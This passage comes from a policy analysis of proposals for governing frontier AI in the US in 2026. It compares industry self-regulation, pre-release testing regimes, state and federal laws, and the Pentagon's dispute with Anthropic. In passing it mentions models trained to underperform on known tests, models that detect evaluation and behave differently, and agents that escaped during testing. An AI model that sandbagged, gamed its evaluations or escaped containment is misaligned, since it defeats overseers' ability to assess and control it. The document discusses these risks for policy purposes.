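The benchmark threshold is unusual because laws on frontier AI often use training compute instead. Compute is easier to count, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But as methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of danger over time. Test scores measure ability more directly, but somebody must test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, and a developer who wanted to escape review could train it to do badly on the known tests. Hassabis expects developers to want the "Frontier Lab" label for its prestige, which is plausible for a company that sells its models on their ability but less so for one that mainly wants to avoid delay.

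A developer that knows the safety tests in advance can also train a model to pass them without making it safer in general. Hassabis would therefore have the body eventually write "held-out" tests, which the labs never see. At first, it would design tests with the labs' help, and it would replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter.

The review period of "up to 30 days" has a maximum but no minimum, so a lab could hand over its model two days before launch. A compulsory scheme would have to define how long the body gets to review a model and what happens if it hasn't finished by then.

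Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger becomes serious enough. This would directly address the race between companies, but he doesn't say who would decide when that point had been reached, or what would happen to a lab that refused to slow down.

Competitors who agree to slow down by delaying their products also risk an antitrust case. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let members of the exchange fix their commissions because the SEC had authority over the practice. An AI body might get similar protection if Congress put a federal agency clearly in charge of it. Companies meeting under the Accord would have a much weaker claim to that protection.

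### What does FINRA have that the AI version lacks?

Hassabis takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. It oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which buy and sell investments for the public. FINRA is a private organisation, but most of its power comes from federal law.

A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA. It pays fees based on its revenue, staff numbers and trading, and these fees cover most of FINRA's costs. To make a new rule, FINRA sends a draft to the SEC, which invites public comments and then approves or rejects it. FINRA's staff inspect the firms. If they find a violation, they can bring a case before a hearing panel, which may impose a fine, suspend or bar individuals, or expel the firm. Expulsion usually ends the firm's brokerage business, because membership is compulsory. A firm that loses can appeal to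 a second panel within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's body | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Voluntary at first; later, every frontier model in the US market must pass | Six companies, by choice |
| Money | Fees from members | Mostly from industry | Each company pays its own auditor |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves them | The body writes the tests; federal oversight, but no named approver | Each company sets its own |
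| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives, in unstated numbers | Each company uses its own directors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, in the compulsory stage | None |
| Appeals | FINRA panel, SEC, federal court | Not described | None |

The lack of fines matters because a regulator will hesitate to punish a late report or a poorly secured test if its only penalty is to keep a product worth billions off the market. Fines would let it punish small failures before they become large ones.

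A company whose model is rejected needs a way to appeal if the test was bad. Courts have also become less willing to let private bodies make such decisions alone. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could ban a model without government review would invite the same challenge.

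FINRA is also a poor guide to how AI should be tested. It mostly examines how firms treat their customers, and does not certify that an investment is safe before anyone sells it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it no longer shows how they differ. Results come without proper margins of error, and a developer may change a system after it has passed.

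Unlike FINRA, a body that tests AI models would also have to protect national security secrets, such as test results showing exactly how a model could help make a weapon. Its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and his co-authors warn that the body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies, or that it could avoid sensitive tests and leave the country to learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.

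### What happened to the plan?

The White House took up the idea quickly. Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July, and three days later Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks. By August a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation was circulating within the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) also reported at the end of the month that progress had stalled, in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

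Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had spoken to Trump separately. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, says they worried about who would sit on the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many other executives supported the idea, but Trump did not agree to it. In September he said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

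The objection deserves an answer even though all three objectors had commercial reasons to oppose the body. Meta and xAI compete with the companies they feared would dominate it, and a coordinated slowdown could reduce sales of Nvidia's chips. Hassabis has an interest too, since Google would help pay for the body and would probably have influence over its early tests.

The plan was dormant in early December. Trump had not signed the order, and the administration was working on deadlines for the Accord instead. He had set up the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Clayton knows the FINRA system because he once chaired the SEC, which supervises it. Even so, he has argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar,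 Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and recommend responses. Its report could revive the plan, though nothing Clayton has said in public suggests that it will.

### Would the largest companies end up in charge?

Regulatory capture would be a serious risk for a body like this. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage investments they created, and could go to another agency if they expected a better grade there. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed.

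That comparison fits the Accord better than it fits Hassabis's body. Companies can shop around for an auditor under the Accord, whereas Hassabis proposes a single standards body. That body would still depend on the companies for money, though. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so it can offend any one of them with little risk to its budget. If five frontier labs funded an AI body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget, and a threat to leave would be hard to ignore. Compulsory fees would remove that threat, but Hassabis's plan has a voluntary stage without them, during which the body would be designing its tests and hiring its staff.

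The companies could also influence the body through their expertise. Most people who can test a frontier model properly work in the private sector, and the first tests would be developed in consultation with the labs. A majority of public members on the board, as at FINRA, helps only if those members stay independent. The Council paper describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities gradually change. Vice-President JD Vance has a broader suspicion. He said that so many frontier companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

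Small developers would escape most of the burden because Hassabis exempts every model below the frontier. But a small company that did reach the frontier might have to delay its only product for a month, while Google could go on selling dozens of others. The small company would also face pressure to pay for stronger security, staff vetting and safety research. Fees in proportion to revenue would ease the financial burden but would not shorten the delay.

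The exemption has its own drawback, which depends on how the body updates its threshold. If the body raises the threshold whenever the best models improve, a model that needed review in January could be exempt by autumn, even though it would be just as good at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview on one measure within five months, so this could happen quickly. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid the problem, but more small developers would cross it every year. A rising threshold may be acceptable for hacking, where a few months' delay helps defenders, but it would be hard to justify for help with biological weapons.

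To reduce capture, the Council proposal would divide the work into three functions with separate structures and funding. The first is writing the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested"; only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for this. The second is building shared testing equipment, which the companies could fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that runs common AI benchmarks. The third is the evaluation itself.

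This is a better arrangement than a single budget, because the companies could pay for expensive computers without gaining influence over the pass mark. Shared equipment might also help small developers, who could use it instead of building their own. The neutral money would most likely have to come from Congress or charities. The sum should be manageable, because writing specifications costs far less than running large-scale tests, but Congress could cut its funding if it disliked the results.

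Evaluators with separate budgets would still have no right to see the models. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator who publishes an unwelcome result may not see the next model. Brokerages, by contrast, must belong to FINRA, whose rules require them to give its inspectors access to their records. An executive order could have set up a voluntary body in August, but requiring private companies to join one, pay for it and submit their models would take an act of Congress.

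## Should a public regulator be able to block a model?

Congress could require testing of frontier models without deciding what happens when a model fails. The tester might only publish the result, or someone might have the power to stop the launch. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for federal law in June 2026, and the plans differ most on this question. Both companies would be subject to the law, so neither is a neutral adviser.

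### Anthropic's plan for an aviation-style regulator

Amodei wants governments to regulate frontier models much as they regulate airliners, and his example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Developers would have to put their models through outside tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that was too dangerous.

In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic supported only transparency rules, because nobody yet knew which tests a law should require. Amodei says the company had learned from its own voluntary policy to be wary of fixed lists of requirements, because items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and his main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview.

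Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which the company intends to support with substantial funding. The framework applies to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would test for four dangers: help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results with each significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risk at least every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would see the unredacted reports, examine the best models, and publish a review of the company's conclusions. Under the White House Accord,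 by contrast, the auditor reports to the company's directors.

The framework is less definite about blocking than Amodei's essay. It offers legislators a set of options, in which an agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or not independent.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
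4. The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggests several safeguards against political favouritism. The agency would have to hold models of equal ability to the same standard, and could not help or punish a company for reasons unrelated to its models' test record or dangerous abilities. Developers could challenge its decisions in court through a fast-track procedure. Legislators could go further and make the agency ask a court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic has a particular reason to want such protection, since the administration restricted two of its models in the same month.

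Each safeguard weakens the agency's power to block a model. If the agency cannot use its own judgement, it can do nothing about a danger that both the company and a qualified evaluator have missed. The framework is also less strict than the FAA's system in that an airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, whereas a model could go on sale unless the agency found a violation.

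### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026). The OpenAI paper proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models. Once CAISI had enough staff and computers, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release.

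CAISI would recommend precautions but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to launch, and would publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it was short of staff, the developer could launch without penalty.

OpenAI reasonably argues that a new institution should build expertise and credibility before taking on more duties, and that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper. But OpenAI also insists in its blueprint that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development, while leaving each lab to decide when to launch its models.

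Publication would put some pressure on a developer. If a company ignored a public warning from federal scientists that its model could help someone make a pathogen, it would alarm its customers and give evidence to anyone who later sued. OpenAI proposes keeping developers accountable for severe harms and barring federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier models. That ban would cover only models that hadn't been evaluated, so a model that had done badly in an evaluation might still qualify for federal use.

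This pressure works best on a company with a good reputation and plenty of money, and would do less to restrain one that needed a successful launch to survive. The deadline also creates a weakness, because a Congress or president who disliked the tests could make them irrelevant by understaffing CAISI.

### Could private testers do the job?

Amodei would accept either a government tester or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He calls the private version "regulatory markets", an idea the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed earlier. The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find good ways to achieve it. Developers have to hire one of these regulators. Private testers can pay higher salaries than the civil service and change their methods without waiting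 for a new regulation.

Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, put a detailed version into a bill in July. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would go through these steps:

1. A testing organisation applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for a licence. It has to explain its methods and how it will keep them up to date.
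2. The developer hires a licensed organisation and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. The organisation reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe its corrections, and the organisation has another seven to judge whether they are adequate.
5. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

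A developer could not suppress a bad report, because the government would already have it. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a tester's licence if models the tester had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the tester had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The developer would still choose its tester, and testers might compete by being lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did. The bill also protects testers from lawsuits over catastrophes except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency. Anthropic suggests that the government rate the testers and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases, perhaps with money from a common industry fund. That would remove most of the reward for leniency. It would also remove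 much of the competition between testers, but they would keep their skill, which is the main benefit of using private testers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would start with government testing and let the government gradually hand it over to private organisations if a healthy market developed. Anthropic would first have developers hire private evaluators, within six months of the law passing, and hopes that a government agency could later supplement or replace them. Anthropic's plan would start sooner, but somebody would have to judge which evaluators were good before the government had much testing experience of its own.

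### What can existing laws do?

The European Union already has the power to take a model off its market. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

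Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before they launch a model.

American states have gone less far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a milder law closer to California's.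 Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which OpenAI's blueprint describes as having the same core requirements as the other two laws.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Anthropic says that much of the document it publishes to comply with SB 53 came from practices it had followed for years. A law like this can stop a company from quietly dropping its precautions, but it does little to improve them.

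| Law or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Training compute | Size test for the main duties | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | 10^26 | For outside verification, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Temporary federal orders in an emergency |
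| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 10^25 | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Several options, through an agency or a court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | No figure | The "most capable" models | None |

The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is seriously flawed because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the law would not cover it. Anthropic's lower threshold allows for more of these efficiency gains, and Anthropic suggests in its framework that Congress may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do.

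### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

A federal law can displace state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

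The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for audits of frontier developers, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep the state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The July text gave developers up to a year to publish their safety frameworks but set no such delay for preemption, so developers might have had neither a state nor a federal duty for months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, warns that the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal transparency rules.

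*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 72 hours, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours.

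A state law that requires faster reports but weaker audits is harder to classify. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is "more protective". Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Comparing the laws provision by provision would probably be the most workable approach.

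Technology companies want a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads their trade association CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state laws are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair complaint about AI laws in general, but it is much weaker against the frontier laws, because their main duties fall on companies with hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

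At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed leaving catastrophic risks to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft that included the freeze.

The two companies also disagree about when federal law should preempt state law. OpenAI would have Congress override state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal law was in place. Anthropic would allow this only if the federal law was at least as strong as the toughest measures in the company's own framework, and only for the specific functions Congress had taken over. Anthropic's condition is better for the public because it gives companies that want uniform rules a reason to accept strict ones.

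### What did the November elections change?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. From January they will choose which bills get a hearing and will be able to force companies to hand over documents.

Democrats will not be able to pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans even if they all voted together. President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every seat filled and every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to do that.

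The leading bill may lose its Republican partner, Obernolte. He had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the start of December he had not accepted Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

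Democrats also disagree among themselves. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals ranging from setting federal safety standards to requiring AI companies to hold a charter, as banks must. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work.

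In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity because it could push Congress towards light regulation of the core risks. A law on incident reports and audits looks more likely before 2029 than a power to block models. National Law Review predicts that the first effect will be investigations, and House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

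The elections may matter more for the states, because a federal law overriding strict state rules is now much less likely and Democrats gained full control of six more state governments.

### One failed test under five systems

Suppose a large American company plans to launch a model worldwide in ten days. Its staff test the model and find that, even with the safeguards on, it gives a biology student substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The managers think the test exaggerates the danger and want to keep to the schedule.

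| System | Who learns of it before launch | Who can stop the launch | How fast | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The internal team; perhaps the auditor and the board committee | The company | Immediately, if it chooses | Nobody outside the company |
| Hassabis's industry body | The body, if its own tests find the same problem or the company passes on the result | At first, only the company; later, the body | Immediately, once a pass is compulsory | Not described |
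| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, if it finishes its tests in time | The company | Immediately, if it chooses | No appeal needed, as CAISI cannot block |
| Amodei's regime | The outside tester, and the government through it | The government, directly or through a court | Days, if the law allows temporary orders | A court, on a fast track |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps nobody outside the company | The company; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model in Europe | Probably weeks or months | The EU's courts |

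Under the Accord, an outsider might never hear about the test. During the industry body's voluntary stage, the company could launch the model despite the body's objections. Once passing became compulsory, the company would have to fix the model or persuade the body that the test was wrong.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, if CAISI recommended a delay or stronger safeguards, the managers could still launch on day ten with a published explanation of why they disagreed. If CAISI hadn't finished testing by its deadline, they could launch without its findings.

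Amodei's regime gives the best chance of a delay, but the outcome would depend on which of Anthropic's options became law. An agency that could issue a temporary order might act within the ten days, but one that had to sue first might not, unless a judge heard the case at once.

This case also exposes a gap in the framework. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the framework's list of these incidents covers things like stolen weights and actual harm, not failed tests. The developer publishes its test results when it releases the model, and the evaluator's review follows the six-monthly risk reports. If the managers kept quiet, the agency might first learn of the problem on launch day. Amodei's essay seems to envisage an outside test of each model, which would close the gap if Congress required the test before release.

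In Europe, the Commission would know about the model because of its size. A company that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, as several American developers have, also promises not to proceed while the risk is unacceptable and to give the Commission a report on the model around the time of release. But the company judges the risk first, and although the Commission could later order the model withdrawn, that would not affect customers in the United States.

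In all five systems, the company knows first and has at least some control over when anyone else finds out. Requiring the company to report a failed test for biological weapons within, say, 72 hours would fix that, and would be useful even where nobody could block the launch. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since it would give licensed testers 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, but that deadline would apply to the testers, not the company.

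### How far does the comparison with aircraft hold?

Aircraft engineers largely agree on what a failed test is. A new airliner must be able to take off safely after losing an engine, and passengers must be able to leave it within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Manufacturers must show that any fault that could destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. They can draw on decades of flight records and accident investigations.

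Nobody can produce a figure like that for a frontier model. Testers can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but that does not establish whether a novice could make one with its help, and fully testing that would be unsafe. Unlike aircraft, models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Anthropic itself calls the evaluation of frontier AI a young discipline.

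Immature tests make mistakes, and when dangerous models are rare, most of the models a test fails can be safe. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models in a year and one is dangerous. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10% of the time. On average, it will fail 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the models it fails will be safe.

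A permanent ban after one failed test would therefore be unreasonable. A hold of a few weeks, while a second team repeats the test, is much easier to justify. It costs some revenue from the two safe models, but it might prevent a catastrophe from the dangerous one. The argument is strongest for biological weapons and weaker for automated research, which is dangerous mainly because of what it might lead to and has no agreed pass mark.

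Defenders of the analogy can also point out that the United States began certifying aircraft in 1926, when the science was immature and the industry had little data, and improved its standards after crashes. AI regulators could learn from incident reports in the same way. However, an air crash kills hundreds of people at most, while an engineered pandemic could kill far more, so a regulator cannot plan to learn from the first one.

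The FAA's experience with the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of relying on private testers. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months. The power to reverse an approval is valuable when the first review fails, but a regulator could not recall open weights after release, so it would have to decide beforehand.

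### Would a regulator protect the largest companies, or arrive too late?

The burden of review would fall hardest on small companies, as it would under an industry body. Strict rules on irreversible releases would also hurt Anthropic's open-weight rivals more than Anthropic, which sells closed models. Anthropic's size test partly answers the objection about small companies, since a start-up below both financial limits would have no duties. But the exemption would also cover a small developer whose model was dangerous. A better solution to both problems would be to apply a narrow test for biological weapons to every developer above the compute threshold and have a public laboratory pay the costs for small firms.

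Agencies can also be slow. In the same essay, Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators, and he wants them to move faster. To limit delays for AI, he would restrict the regulator to four risks, while OpenAI would let a company launch once the review deadline passes. Congress could combine the two by letting most late reviews lapse but extending the hold once, for a fixed period, if early results suggested that the model could help with biological weapons. The company could then predict its longest possible delay, and officials could not block a model by doing nothing.

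The objection about internal use is harder to answer, because a regulator that controls only a model's release cannot stop agents from escaping during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, or thieves from stealing the weights before release.

Several plans rely on reports about internal use instead of requiring permission for it. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would include internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones on sale. OpenAI wants certified assessors to examine "highly capable internal deployments" periodically. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and its outside testers would review that use too. Three months is a long time at the current pace of AI development, so a company should also have to notify the regulator when it first gives its own staff a model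 with a new dangerous ability. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving its staff Claude Mythos Preview, and sending the result to a regulator the same day would have taken very little extra work.

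## How far can a government steer AI companies it does not own?

Congress has not given any regulator the power to block a frontier model, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two off the market with one letter, without needing to own any part of the company that received it. This is an example of soft nationalisation, in which a state directs private companies through contracts, orders, export controls or stakes, without full ownership. Regulators normally apply one published rule to every company, whereas officials practising soft nationalisation usually deal with one company at a time, often using powers that Congress created for something else.

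In the spring of 2026 the US government, as a customer, tried to control the permitted uses of Claude. That summer it restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also limited when the companies could release them.

### What did the Department of War and Anthropic each want?

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see what the department did with the model, so it had no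 technical way to enforce these terms.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, agencies can lawfully buy more location records than any human staff could read, but an AI system could turn them into a file on every citizen.

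On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

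The department's position rests on a good principle. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's directors. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their equipment will do what they ask. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Such an arrangement would be unworkable in combat.

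A good principle also supported Anthropic's position. A company that knows its product's faults may reasonably decline to sell it for work in which those faults could kill people. "Lawful" is also a weak limit where the law is out of date or the government's own lawyers interpret it. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

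These principles are compatible as long as the department can buy elsewhere, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it at about the time the talks collapsed. They would conflict if every capable supplier refused the same use. An elected government would then have a stronger case for compelling them, but Congress would be a better place to settle the question than a contract negotiation, because it could define an autonomous weapon or limit surveillance for all suppliers.

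### How did the government punish Anthropic?

The government did more than end the contract. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within days the department's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days.

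The California court found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal declaration, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him "we are very close here."

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The courts then ruled as follows:

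- In March, the California court temporarily blocked the designation under Section 3252, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.
- In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, reports that the judges saw Anthropic's risk as mainly financial, while the department was buying equipment during a war.
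- On 27 August, the California court gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in Section 3252. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also did not act as though it feared sabotage, since in April the National Security Agency, part of the same department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

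The D.C. Circuit judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude with restrictions that stop it from performing certain tasks. The risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

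The majority identified a real problem. Anthropic can't change an installed model, but it can train the next one differently, and a trained refusal is harder for a buyer to spot than a contract clause. However, every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading, the department could probably exclude almost any of them after a similar disagreement. That gives the department a great deal of bargaining power.

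Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the government may keep requiring contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's judgment rejected the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. After the September decision, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

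### What did the June executive order allow?

Trump's executive order of 2 June, an instruction to federal agencies, set up a voluntary scheme for testing models. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic ten days later was compulsory, while the White House's approach to OpenAI later that month was only a request. The three actions had different legal force, though press accounts sometimes conflate them.

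Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to be a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come some time before the public one. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

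Officials had 60 days to design this scheme, until about 1 August, so it was not ready when the government intervened in June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

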